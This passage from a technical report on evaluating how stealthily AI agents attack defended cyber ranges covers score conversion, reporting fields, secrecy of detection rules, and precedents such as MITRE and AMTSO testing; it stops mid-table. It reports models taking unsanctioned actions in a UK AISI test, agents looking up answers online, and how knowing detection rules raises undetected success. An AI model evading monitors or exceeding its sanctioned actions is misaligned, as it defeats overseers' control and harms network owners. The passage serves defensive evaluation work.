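r = [pₙ ÷ (1 − pₙ)] ÷ [pₒ ÷ (1 − pₒ)]

Here *p*ₒ is an agent's rate on the old version and *p*ₙ its rate on the new one. Suppose three agents score 60%, 40% and 20% on the old version and 40%, 23% and 10% on the new one. In each case *r* is about 0.44. An agent that scored 50% on the old version before being withdrawn would be expected to score about 31% on the new one. Multiplying the odds by *r* works better than subtracting a fixed number of points, which could push a low score below zero.

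The accuracy of the conversion depends on the results from agents tested on both versions. With 20 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between 50% and 31% is about 15 percentage points for one agent. Averaging the differences for three agents lowers it to about 9 points, which is still large. The agents also have to shift by similar ratios. If one gets stealthier on the new version while the others get easier to catch, no single conversion will work, and the evaluator should start a new series.

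### The break in AISI's results

AISI's July 2026 evaluation was a form of overlap, comparing an existing range with a new one using seven models and 122 runs. AISI made 43 of the runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving 44 for the other five models. If AISI split those evenly, each model had only four or five runs per range, far too few to link two series reliably. Because of the misconfigured prompts, a difference in results between the ranges could also be partly due to different instructions.

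AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5 and the tenth to GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators need a rule for scoring such runs before testing begins. If Mythos 5 had reached its objective in 17 of its 34 unaffected runs and in none of the other nine, its success rate would be 50% if AISI excluded the nine as invalid and about 40% if it counted them as failures. Excluding them could overstate the success rate of a model that breaks the rules mostly when it is stuck, while counting them as failures could penalize a model for a faulty prompt. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the scoring rule changes the result.

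AISI resumed testing in October with live monitoring. Since then, its cyber tests have not included open internet access by default, and staff have to justify granting it. AISI also redesigned its evaluations, after promising extra checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

Each change could affect a stealth score. Agents without internet access may succeed less often because they can't download tools. Clearer instructions and solvable tasks should raise success. Live monitoring has no direct effect if it only notifies staff, but AISI said it would also be able to block actions. A blocked agent may fail or try something else, and if staff stop the run, the evaluator won't learn how it would have ended. Suppose an agent's undetected success rate falls from 30% in June to 20% in November. Readers couldn't tell whether the defenders' detection had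 improved or the agent had lost its internet access.

The remedy would usually be to run the same agents under the old and new conditions, but AISI stopped using the old conditions because they weren't safe. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated replications of the July evaluation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Simulations like these might be a safer way to compare the two conditions.

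Older transcripts could also help estimate the rate of undetected success under the new internet rule. If an agent never used the internet in a run, it would probably have acted the same way without it. Suppose this was the case in 14 of 20 old runs, and 6 of those 14 were undetected successes. The other 6 runs could have gone either way without internet access, so the rate under the new rule would be between 6/20 and 12/20, or 30% and 60%. This range is wide, and it doesn't account for the new monitoring or task design.

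The break is probably smaller in AISI's other evaluations, which the institute says already had fine-grained network controls. But it also affects other evaluators. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after separate incidents, and Reuters reported on 31 August that it had resumed them with new safeguards. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises evaluators to limit agents' permissions and use login details that expire quickly. An agent that loses its access partway through a long attack may score lower for that reason alone. Evaluators who adopt such controls should give the test a new version number, even if the range and its rule set stay the same.

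## What would a shared report have to contain?

A version number is useful only if the evaluator also reports what that version contained. Suppose an evaluator publishes only that its agent reached the objective undetected in 28% of runs. A second evaluator, which has tested a different agent on a different range, would need about a dozen more facts to tell whether the two scores are comparable.

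### What a second evaluator needs to know

Some of these facts describe the attacker. The objective and the starting point determine how much of the network the agent must cross, and therefore how many sensors it passes. The second evaluator also needs the model's exact version, the company that served it, the safeguards in force, the scaffold and the limits on each run. These limits can affect how stealthy the agent is as well as whether it succeeds. StealthBench cut off every command after 30 seconds, although some of its tasks required a 60-second wait after the agent sent too many requests. Dawson and Wood mention this as one possible cause of the careless behaviour they saw.

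The report should quote any text about detection in the prompt, or state that there was none. It's unclear how much instructions about detection help. According to Dawson and Wood, the real-world agents whose mistakes inspired their tasks made those mistakes "even when explicitly instructed otherwise".

The report would also have to describe the defence: the version of the range and its background activity, the detection stack, the exact rule set, and the definition of a qualifying alert with its cut-off. The definition should also cover how a run is scored when the scorer gets no answer. In StealthBench, an unreadable verdict from a judge counts as a vote that the agent failed. A crashed sensor instead favours the agent, because it makes the run look undetected.

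The results themselves should be counts. Suppose the eighteen valid runs in the earlier finance-server example divided like this:

| | Qualifying alert | No qualifying alert |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reached | 7 | 5 |
| Objective not reached | 4 | 2 |

The agent went unnoticed in 7 of all 18 runs, or 39%, which adds a third figure to the 28% and 42% already calculated. An evaluator could honestly publish any of the three as a stealth score, but a reader who has the four counts can calculate them all.

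The report should state how many runs were excluded for each agent, and why. NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 did. An agent that did this in a stealth test might look perfectly stealthy because it never touched the defended part of the range.

For each run, the report should also give the time of the first qualifying alert and the time the agent reached its objective, or the length of the run if there was no alert.

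The false-alarm rate comes from running the range with its simulated staff but no agent. The evaluator should report both the number of qualifying alerts and the hours observed, because a short quiet period proves little. If no alert occurs in *H* hours, then with 95% confidence:

false alarms per hour ≤ 3 ÷ H (approximately)

One day without a false alarm is therefore consistent with a rate of 0.125 an hour, at which 71% of ten-hour attack runs would contain at least one. To show that fewer than 5% would, an evaluator would need about 585 hours, or 24 days, without a false alarm. Running ten copies of the range in parallel would cut this to two and a half days. Evaluators who trace each alert back to the agent's actions need far fewer hours.

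The last item is uncertainty. Each interval needs a note on whether it covers repeated runs of the same tasks or runs on new tasks, since the two intervals can be very different.

### What existing guidance covers

The most direct advice on what to disclose comes from ISED, the Canadian industry department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its post in a series by members of the International Network, recommends that evaluators state, at minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest.

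ISED also wants nearly every evaluation to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. If an AI model does the scoring, evaluators should disclose its version, its prompt and how much people checked its scores.

ISED's advice covers most of the facts about the attacker, the scoring method and uncertainty. It adds the evaluator's relationship with the developer, which a stealth report also needs. A definition of a qualifying alert would fit under the method. But the advice doesn't mention rule sets, excluded runs, time to first alert or false alarms on a network without an attack, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still leave out the facts that most affect a stealth score.

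The American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is apparently still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft in its own guidance, and a list of updates on NIST's website in early December showed no final version. The list also omits the January draft, so this is weak evidence. A final text might also have a different number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced a draft about how much AI helps people carry out tasks, numbers that draft SP 2400-801. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

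Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through each of the draft's practices, which include defining the objective, documenting the test settings, tracking and debugging runs, estimating uncertainty, and qualifying claims. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft treats internet access as a particularly important decision.

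The draft would therefore help evaluators report the objective, the agent's settings, the counts and the uncertainty, and its advice on debugging is relevant to excluded runs. None of the practices Princeton discusses concerns a defender's rule set, alerts or false alarms. Smith also reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured, stable tasks and less suitable for tasks that are dynamic or involve people, both of which are true of a range with a live security team.

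The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further by having evaluators report how results vary from run to run on each task. This would be valuable in stealth tests. Two agents might each go undetected in half their runs, one because it always evades detection in the same five of ten scenarios, the other because it has an even chance in every scenario. Their averages would be the same, but a defender could deal with the first agent by improving coverage of those five scenarios.

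*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 papers and 12 interviews, is the closest thing to a consensus checklist from 2026. Its reporting items cover baselines, sensitivity analyses, decision criteria set in advance, conditions that prevent comparison, and disputes about interpretation. A second score under another rule set would be a good sensitivity analysis, and a difference in detection stacks should be reported as a condition that prevents comparison. But these items are general, so an evaluator has to already know that the rule set matters.

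Other checklists are tied to particular research areas. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes one called VERSIO-AI, and compares it with a 19-item guideline for language models in clinical prediction and a 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning. Ideally, VERSIO-AI would become part of the reporting framework for each type of evaluation, and stand alone only where no framework exists. The stealth fields could likewise supplement a general report.

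Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers how to design, run and report tests of whether a model responds appropriately to a request, rather than tests of what the model can do.

### Formats that could carry the data

Evaluators already record much of this in machine-readable form. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, writes a log containing the task, model, settings, messages, tool calls, scores, errors and token use. Dawson and Wood store their runs in another format, ATIF, with a timestamp and token counts for every action, and also export the runs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does and when. Such logs could fill in most of the attacker's side of the report automatically, but they contain only what passed through the agent's software, so alerts have to come from another source.

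MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue supplies common names and identifiers for an attacker's goals, which it calls tactics, and the ways of achieving them, which it calls techniques. For example, "Lateral Movement", or moving between machines, is tactic TA0008. An evaluator could use the catalogue to report the stage of the first alert as well as its time. This would help when comparing a fast model with a slow one, because the two may be at different stages of an attack after the same two hours. ATT&CK doesn't record whether anyone noticed a step. It also changes over time, so the report has to state the version used.

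Detection rules have open formats too. Sigma is both a rule format and a public collection of rules written in it. Each rule can include a unique identifier, a severity level, known causes of false alarms and ATT&CK labels. Software translates the rule into a monitoring product's query language, so two evaluators with the same Sigma file may run slightly different searches. They should report the file's version, the product and the translator's version. Suricata's network rules have their own identifiers and revision numbers.

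For alerts, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security events from different products the same field names and structure. This makes it easier to apply one definition of a qualifying alert to several stacks. Even with OCSF, one vendor may mark as "high" what another marks as "low".

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Security Alert Standard. They want companies that provide AI agents to use it to warn others about real threats, rather than to report test results, and they recommend that industry consortia or standards bodies lead its development. A threat report describes something that happened, whereas a test result must also include the runs in which nothing was detected. The two could still describe the agent and the alert in the same way, so that a company receiving a warning could look up how its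 own type of detector had performed against similar agents.

The report would also need a small file that joins the agent's records to the defence's. For each run, it would list an identifier, whether the run was valid, whether and when the agent reached its objective, and when the first qualifying alert came. It would also have to record any difference between the two sides' clocks. Suppose the agent's log shows it reading the target file at 14:10:00, and the sensor dates the first alert to 14:09:20, but the sensor's clock was a minute slow. The alert came at 14:10:20, so under a rule that stops counting at the objective, the run is an undetected success. Without the clock correction, the alert would appear to have come 40 seconds before the agent reached its objective.

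### A completed report for StealthBench

Dawson and Wood published unusually full details, so their result for Claude Opus 4.8 is a good test of the form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Exploit a small web application and recover a hidden string, in 14 tasks |
| Model and safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 through a reseller, default safeguards; no dated version in the list of models |
| Scaffold and budget | One tool for recording thoughts and one for running commands; 50 turns; 30 seconds per command |
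| Instructions about stealth | None |
| Range | 14 public task environments |
| Detection stack and rule set | **Blank**: three AI judges take their place |
| Definition of detection | At least two of three judges fail the run |
| Valid runs | 117 |
| Objective reached | 63 passed by the judges, 32 failed |
| Objective not reached | 22; **verdicts blank** in the results table |
| Excluded runs | Reasons given; **number blank** for this model |
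| Time to first alert | **Blank**: no sensors |
| False-alarm rate | **Blank** |
| Uncertainty | **Blank** in the results table |
| Relationship with developer | The authors describe themselves as security researchers; no developer affiliation |

Some of the blanks are easy to fill. The released verdicts should show how the judges voted on the 22 unsolved runs, and the clock times in the transcripts would give the time to the objective. The false-alarm rate, which here would be how often the judges fail an agent that behaved discreetly, is harder because measuring it would take a comparison with human experts.

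The form also reveals a small inconsistency. Dawson and Wood leave runs without a set of verdicts out of every denominator, but their total of 771 includes one run with an incomplete set. One run hardly changes the rates, but the report should specify whether an incomplete set makes a run invalid.

Readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves, but it depends heavily on whether they are asking about the same tasks or new ones. Opus 4.8's equally weighted rate of 45.0% comes from five tasks on which it passed every run, seven on which it passed none and two with mixed results. If the same 14 tasks were repeated, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, or slightly more, because the calculation assumes the twelve unmixed tasks would always give the same result. For a new set of 14 similar tasks, it would be about 13 points. NIST AI 800-3 makes this distinction between accuracy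 on a fixed benchmark and generalized accuracy. A report that gave only the 1.5-point figure would greatly overstate how precisely StealthBench measures performance on new targets.

The same form for Irregular's Evasion tasks would have many more gaps, including the objective, the definition of detection and the counts.

### How much can a small evaluator manage?

Fifteen fields may be too many for a researcher working alone. *Evaluation Cards* notes that forms filled in by hand duplicate effort and that few people adopt them. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. An evaluator could easily game the false alarm rate by measuring it on a range with almost no simulated staff and reporting a very low figure, unless the form also included a field for background activity.

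The objection is strongest against forms filled in by hand. Software can copy the model, settings, limits, counts and times from the logs, which also avoids errors like the one in the Network's joint exercise, where the published conclusions swapped the two models. The evaluator would still have to write the definition of detection and explain the exclusions, but a careful evaluator needs both before scoring anyway. The only field that requires much extra is the run without an attack. It takes machine time but little staff time, and there are no AI model fees unless the stack includes a model.

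ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to the system's risk and potential impact. A government institute whose result may affect a model's release could reasonably be required to complete every field, while a researcher testing a weaker public model could report less. The minimum report should contain whatever readers can't reconstruct and whatever could reverse their reading of the score. It can omit the interval, because readers can calculate a rough one from the counts. It can also omit time to first alert if the definition of detection includes a cut-off, although including it takes little effort.

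What is left fits in a paragraph. An invented example:

> Model M (3 March version, safeguards off) ran in scaffold S 1.4 with a limit of 50 million tokens. It started inside range R 2.1, with 40 simulated staff, and had to read one file on the finance server. The prompt included a warning that alerts would count against the agent. The passive detector used rule set D, version 7.2. Any alert of medium severity or above counted if it came before the agent read the file. Two of the 20 runs crashed. In the other 18, the agent read the file 12 times, 5 of them without an alert, and failed 6 times, 2 of them without an alert. In 48 hours with no agent, the detector raised one such alert. The developer paid for the test but did not review the text.

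One false alarm in 48 hours suggests about a 19% chance of at least one in a ten-hour run. False alarms may therefore account for a few of the seven detected successes, and the true undetected success rate may be somewhat above 28%. Outside readers could not work this out without the last two counts.

Evaluators should mark any field they don't fill in as "not measured" or "withheld". Otherwise, readers can't tell why a false-alarm rate is missing: the evaluator may never have run the range without an agent, or may have done so and kept the figure private.

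## How much of the detection method can stay secret?

An evaluator who writes "withheld" on the form may be protecting the detection rules, the design of the range, the way it prompted the model, or the transcripts of runs in which the agent went unnoticed. Each needs a separate decision about secrecy, because each would help an attacker in a different way if published and hide different mistakes from outsiders if withheld.

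### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Attackers could study published detection rules to learn what a network's sensors miss. Developers could also train later models on these rules, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then partly measure what a model remembers. Some evaluators have to keep their rules secret. A commercial product's licence may forbid customers to publish its rules, and a rule based on classified intelligence could reveal how an agency learned about a hacking group.

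But outsiders can't tell whether a secret rule set works well. Suppose an evaluator wants an alert after ten failed sign-ins within five minutes but types "five seconds". The rule almost never fires, agents look stealthier than they are, and the published score doesn't reveal the mistake. Anyone who read the rule could spot it. Someone who read the whole set might also notice that it has forty rules for break-ins and none for data leaving the network.

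Knowing the range design can help an agent more directly, because an agent that already knows where the finance server is doesn't have to look for it and so faces an easier test than its predecessors did. Ranges are also expensive to build, and some may be modelled on a real organisation's network. But readers know that a router fault let agents skip a stage of Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it. An evaluator can usually publish the number of machines, the security products, any known faults and whether anyone responds to alerts, while keeping the map private.

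Prompts are the easiest to divide into public and private parts. Some of the text may be advice that makes the model a better attacker, and that advice would also help criminals with access to the same model. Readers most need to know what the agent had to do, which systems it could attack and whether alerts would count against it, and the sentences with this information are mostly harmless to publish. AISI's July runs included misconfigured prompts, so an evaluator who withholds the whole prompt may be hiding a cause of the score.

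Transcripts of undetected runs are the riskiest to publish, because each one records an attack that the defences missed and may reveal unfixed flaws. Irregular left out the technical details of vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Astra discovered, since deployed systems may still have them. That is a good reason, but it doesn't explain why Irregular also left its Evasion tasks undefined.

Yet the score depends on the undetected runs, so they are also the ones most worth checking. In such a run, the agent may have found the answer online, or a sensor may have crashed. When NIST built AI reviewers to find cheating in transcripts, it started with "overzealous" ones and then reduced the false positives, so that it was less likely to miss a type of behaviour entirely. Someone outside the evaluator's team should review the transcripts of undetected runs in a similar way, even if the public never sees them.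 Releasing only the transcripts of detected runs would be a poor compromise, because outsiders could not check any of the agent's successes.

### Does publication ruin a detector?

Publishing a detection rule does not make it useless, since much of the world's network defence relies on rules that any attacker can read. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 691 detection strategies and 1,739 analytics for company systems in the October 2025 edition of the public ATT&CK catalogue. An analytic describes a pattern of events that defenders should look for, such as new cloud functions followed by unusual behaviour from new service accounts. The Sigma and Splunk collections contain thousands of more detailed public rules.

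Public rules still work partly because an attacker who has read them all doesn't know which ones a particular company uses, or with what thresholds and exclusions. They also work because some behaviour is hard for an attacker to change. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, grades analytics by how hard they are to evade. The lowest grade covers "ephemeral values" such as a file's hash, which changes whenever the file does. Higher grades go to analytics that look for things an attacker would find difficult to alter, and to those that use data an attacker can't easily manipulate. Publishing a rule of the lowest grade could make it useless within days, while publishing a high-grade rule should weaken it much less.

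An evaluator could measure the loss by running the same agent on the same range under two conditions, with and without the rule set in its instructions:

cost of publication = *S*(*a*, *d* | rules known) − *S*(*a*, *d* | rules unknown)

If putting the detection rules in the agent's prompt raises its undetected success rate from 25% to 28%, secrecy protects very little. If the rate rises to 60%, publishing the rules would do real harm. But the 25% would also be less reassuring, because it applies only to attackers who don't know the rules, and a company's former employees, suppliers and earlier intruders may know them. About 30 runs per condition would usually reveal the larger difference, while the smaller one would take about 3,400. Putting the rules in the prompt is a harsher test than leaving them somewhere in a model's training data, so the result is closer to a worst case.

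A published rule set may lose value as a test sooner than as a defence. A company benefits from any rule that catches some attackers, but an evaluator needs the rules to be equally unfamiliar to every model it compares. Evaluators can reduce this conflict by publishing the old rules in full once a new version of the test has replaced them. Outsiders can then check the old scores without the evaluator revealing the current rules. This doesn't work for rules under a restrictive licence or from a classified source, and the old rules may still resemble the current ones.

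### A public rule set beside a private one

An evaluator with a passive detector can score the same saved runs with both a public and a private rule set. Anyone with the telemetry can check the public score, and the private rules provide a control for what models may have learned. ISED recommends the same precaution for question sets, with some questions held back from release. In this invented example, the evaluator publishes the first rule set after testing agent 1 and tests agent 2 a year later:

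| Undetected success rate | Public rules | Private rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, before publication | 30% | 20% |
| Agent 2, a year later | 55% | 25% |

The rate rises by 25 points under the public rules and by only 5 under the private ones. The extra 20 points could mean that agent 2 has learned the public rules, or that it has improved mainly at the kinds of attack those rules cover badly. With 20 runs per agent, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 20 points, ignoring any gain from pairing, so it could easily be chance. With 100 runs per agent, the standard error falls to about 9 points.

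If the public and private sets of detection rules usually flag the same runs, outsiders have some reason to think the private set isn't very different from the public one. That agreement doesn't show that the private rules are good.

### Sharing with some people and hosting for others

Evaluators can also give different people different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers. For a stealth test, the split might look like this:

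| | Public | Trusted evaluators | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Sources, size, stages of an attack covered | Full rule set | Public details only |
| Range | Size, products, background activity, known faults | Disk images and layout | Public details only |
| Prompt | Objective, permissions, any text about detection | Full prompt | Full prompt |
| Transcripts | Times, tokens and outcome of every run | Full transcripts and telemetry | Transcripts of its own model, with range details removed |

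The model's developer sees less of the detection method than a trusted evaluator does because it could train its next model against the rules. That model would score better but might not be stealthier on any other network. The detector's maker should also learn which events its product missed, since it is the one that can fix the gap.

Sharing in tiers gives the public no proof until someone in the second column checks the work and publishes a view. If another institute re-scores the runs and gets the same result, readers know the calculation was right, but they still have to trust both institutes' opinion of the rules.

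When even trusted evaluators can't have a copy of the range, one evaluator can host it and let the others bring their agents. All the agents then face the same defences, provided the host keeps the range fixed. But any mistake in the range affects everyone's results, and the host may see prompts and scaffolds that the other evaluators would rather keep private.

The host also has to limit what visitors learn about the rules. If it reports only "detected" or "not detected" for each run, 20 runs can reveal at most 20 bits of information. A patient visitor could work out much of the rule set if the host reports the name and time of every alert.

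### An inspector and a fingerprint

An independent inspector can examine everything under a confidentiality agreement, re-score the saved runs and publish only the conclusions. The inspector can also run a standard set of attack events through the detection rules and report how many were flagged. A statement such as "The rules flagged 41 of 50 test events, and the published score is correct" would give readers much of what they need without revealing a rule. The findings are only as reliable as the inspector, so the report should disclose who did the inspection, who paid for it and what the evaluator held back.

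A cryptographic fingerprint can prove that the evaluator didn't change the rules after seeing the results. Before the first run, the evaluator publishes:

*c* = *H*(*s* ‖ *R*)

*R* is the exact file of rules, *s* is a long random number called a salt, and ‖ joins the two. *H* is a hash function, like those used to identify disk images. After the test, the evaluator gives *R* and *s* to the inspector, who recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. A secure hash function makes it infeasible to find a different file and salt with the same hash, so a match shows that *R* existed, unaltered, before the test.

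Without the salt, outsiders might guess the rules. Suppose they suspect that the evaluator used one of 5,000 versions of a public collection with one of 200 plausible thresholds. They could hash all one million combinations in hours and look for a match. A random 256-bit salt gives each combination about 10⁷⁷ possible salts, too many to search.

The evaluator can also publish a separate salted fingerprint for each rule. If a developer disputes a detection, the evaluator can reveal only the rule that raised the alert and prove it was in the original set. The other rules stay secret, but the number of fingerprints shows how many there are.

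A fingerprint doesn't show that the detection rules are good, since even an empty file has one. It also doesn't show that the evaluator used the rules it committed to, so someone has to re-score the telemetry. An evaluator could cheat by publishing the fingerprints of ten rule sets in different places and later revealing only the set with the most convenient score. To prevent this, the evaluator should register a single fingerprint for each test in a public place, and the fingerprinted file should include the definition of a qualifying alert and the scoring program. Detectors that run in a vendor's cloud remain a problem, because the evaluator doesn't have their rules and can't compute the fingerprint.

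### How MITRE tests other companies' detectors

Security vendors have long had their products tested while keeping the inner workings private. In MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, they volunteer their products for a simulated attack. MITRE's analysts choose a known hacking group, a second team recreates the group's methods in an attack on a mock network, and detection engineers work out what a product should notice, as Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. In one round, MITRE gave each vendor two identical eight-machine environments to install its product in, according to the security company CyCraft (2021). This is a form of hosted testing in which the detector's owner brings it to the evaluator's environment.

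MITRE judges a detector by the evidence it produces. Early criteria, quoted by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, required the data to be "demonstrably and logically related" to what the attackers did, so an unrelated alert that fired at the same moment as an attack step earned no credit. MITRE also publishes screenshots, as Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* notes. These let outsiders check that a product detected a step without seeing the rule behind it. A stealth evaluator could publish the same evidence for detected runs, but not for undetected runs, because they produce no alert to show.

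Vendors may adjust their products during the evaluation. According to the vendor Kaspersky, products start with default settings, and MITRE attaches a "Configuration Change" label to any detection that depended on later tuning. After the detection tests in the 2024 round, vendors had a day for changes and retests, and could add rules or collect more telemetry. The label lets readers distinguish what a customer would get with default settings from what an expert could achieve after seeing the attack. Stealth evaluators who tune a rule set after early runs could likewise publish the scores from before and after the tuning.

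MITRE has also made it harder for vendors to look good by raising alerts about everything. In 2024 it added harmless background activity, tracked false positives and reported the number and severity of each product's alerts. Even so, some vendors turned all kinds of noise into alerts, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). Forrester reports that in 2025 MITRE dropped one of its protection tests because it was too hard to tell legitimate administration from the attack. A stealth evaluator with a secret range might also drop a scenario, and nobody outside would know it had existed.

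MITRE does not rank the products. *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, an older statement from MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that used to run the programme, says readers won't find scores or ratings. Vendors calculate their own. In 2023, only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage by counting attack steps that their products had logged without raising an alert. All three used the same public results, so publishing the data doesn't make scores comparable unless the evaluator also sets the scoring rule.

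MITRE announces the attackers in its evaluations in advance, and Techzine calls the result an open-book test. Even with this notice, the average detection score was 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. In 2024, vendors matched MITRE's criteria by choosing settings that customers would have found unworkable. The average was close to 100% by 2025, but weaker vendors had left, so tuning explains only part of the rise. An AI developer that knew a stealth test's rules would have the same incentive to prepare for the test rather than for real networks.

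### Why vendors stayed away

The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all skipped the 2025 round and gave similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers, and Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing resources.

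MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that the evaluations take a lot of work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), he also acknowledged that MITRE might have made the 2025 test too hard and that a forum in which vendors helped set its objectives had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor pointed to the new count of alerts and the addition of cloud systems. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater" in which companies spend heavily on publicity rather than better security.

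Infosecurity Magazine's account of why companies left the programme does not mention fear of exposing detection methods. Letting companies keep their rules secret was therefore not enough to make them stay. The departures also make the published results less representative, because a vendor that expects to do badly can stay away.

### What anti-malware testers require

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit body of testers and vendors, relies more on procedure. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to send vendors a plan at least five working days before a test. The plan must describe the environment, the product settings, the scoring and the evidence vendors will receive. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a public plan for testing AI security products, follows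 a newer version of the standard.

The 2019 standard requires testers to tell vendors enough about the malware samples to show why they are relevant, but not so much that a vendor could influence the result. It also considers it unfair to show the samples in advance to only some vendors. A stealth evaluator could similarly announce how it chose its rules and which stages of an attack they cover, without releasing the rules.

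Vendors that choose to become "participants" must also disclose any feature that makes accurate testing harder and any material difference between the tested product and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a version built to do especially well in a test a "golden sample". The AI equivalent would be a model version that a developer had trained to behave differently on a known range. Participants can put confidential items on an "exceptions" list, which the tester sees but doesn't publish. No vendor, participant or not, may change a product to affect a test in progress.

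After the test, AMTSO reviews the data and the vendors' feedback, and posts whether the tester met the standard. Its review covers only the process, and the standard states that it does not assure the accuracy of results. A tester could therefore comply fully while using samples that turn out to be too easy.

Unlike MITRE, testers under the 2019 standard don't need a vendor's consent. A vendor may ask to be left out, but the tester can refuse unless the test plan offered an opt-out. In AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), only two of the eight vendors, Avast and Avira, took participant status, and the lab published results for products from all eight. Evaluators of AI agents can likewise test any publicly available model without the developer's consent, but not unreleased models or versions with their safeguards off.

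AMTSO adopted guidance on AI agents on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page. The guidance concerns products that protect an organisation's own agents from manipulation, rather than defences against agents that attack networks, but many of the same problems arise. The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) asks testers to disclose what they tested, what they left out and where the results may not generalise. If the results could reveal a new way past a product, testers should arrange for a fix before publication or redact the details. They should keep full logs either way.

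The draft also prefers observable evidence, such as logs and network records, to a vendor's own account of what its product detected. Some products report only combined totals, in which case testers should state the limitation and may have to rely on what they can observe themselves, such as whether stolen data reached a server they control. In a stealth test, this would show that the agent had succeeded but not whether the defences had detected it. An evaluator whose detector gives only a total for the whole series can't match alerts to runs, so it can't calculate an undetected success rate.

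## Can tests with secret detectors be linked by common reference runs?

Laboratories that can't share an instrument can still compare their results by measuring samples of the same material. Evaluators with secret detection stacks could similarly run the same fixed agents, called reference agents, against their own stacks. Each evaluator would publish only the number of runs and how many had a qualifying alert. A count out of 40 runs has 41 possible values, so outsiders would learn less than six bits of information about the rules from it.

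### How proficiency testing works

Laboratories routinely compare themselves through proficiency testing. The rules for organising it are in an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for the competence of proficiency testing providers* (2023). According to its final draft, a provider prepares a batch of items, checks that they are uniform and stable, and sends them to the participating laboratories. Each laboratory measures its item and reports the result. The provider then compares the result with an assigned value, which may come from the way it made the item, from an expert laboratory or from the participants' consensus. A common score is:

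z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation for proficiency assessment

The standard deviation here is roughly the spread expected from laboratories that do the work properly. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score further from zero calls for action. If a water sample has an assigned value of 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.2 scores 2.4 and gets a warning.

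A good score is evidence that a laboratory is competent at that particular measurement. Providers keep participants' identities confidential and must plan for collusion. In blind schemes, the test item looks like an ordinary customer's sample, so the laboratory can't take special care with it. Stealth evaluators could likewise avoid telling human defenders when they are facing the reference agent, since defenders might try harder if they knew.

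Detection rates don't fit this scheme directly, because there is no correct rate. A laboratory that reports 11.2 when the sample contains 10 has made an error, but a stack that detects a reference agent in 70% of runs isn't more accurate than one that detects it in 40%. Reference runs therefore measure how strict a stack is and don't certify the evaluator.

Proficiency testing would suit the scoring step better. ISO/IEC describes schemes in which participants process supplied data instead of taking measurements themselves. A provider could send every evaluator the same recorded runs, a public rule set and a definition of a qualifying alert. Each run would then have a correct verdict, and an evaluator that returned a different one would have made a mistake or read the definition differently.

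### A formula with one number for each stack

To link two stacks, suppose that each stack has a single strictness and each agent a single stealth, and that:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = strictness of the stack − stealth of the agent

Here *p* is the chance that a run has a qualifying alert, and the left side is the log-odds of detection. Strictness covers the whole test environment, including the range and its background activity. Under this formula, moving from one stack to another multiplies every agent's odds of detection by the same number, as in the conversion between old and new versions of a range.

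In this invented example, evaluators A and B make 40 runs with the reference agent, and only A has access to a new model:

| | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
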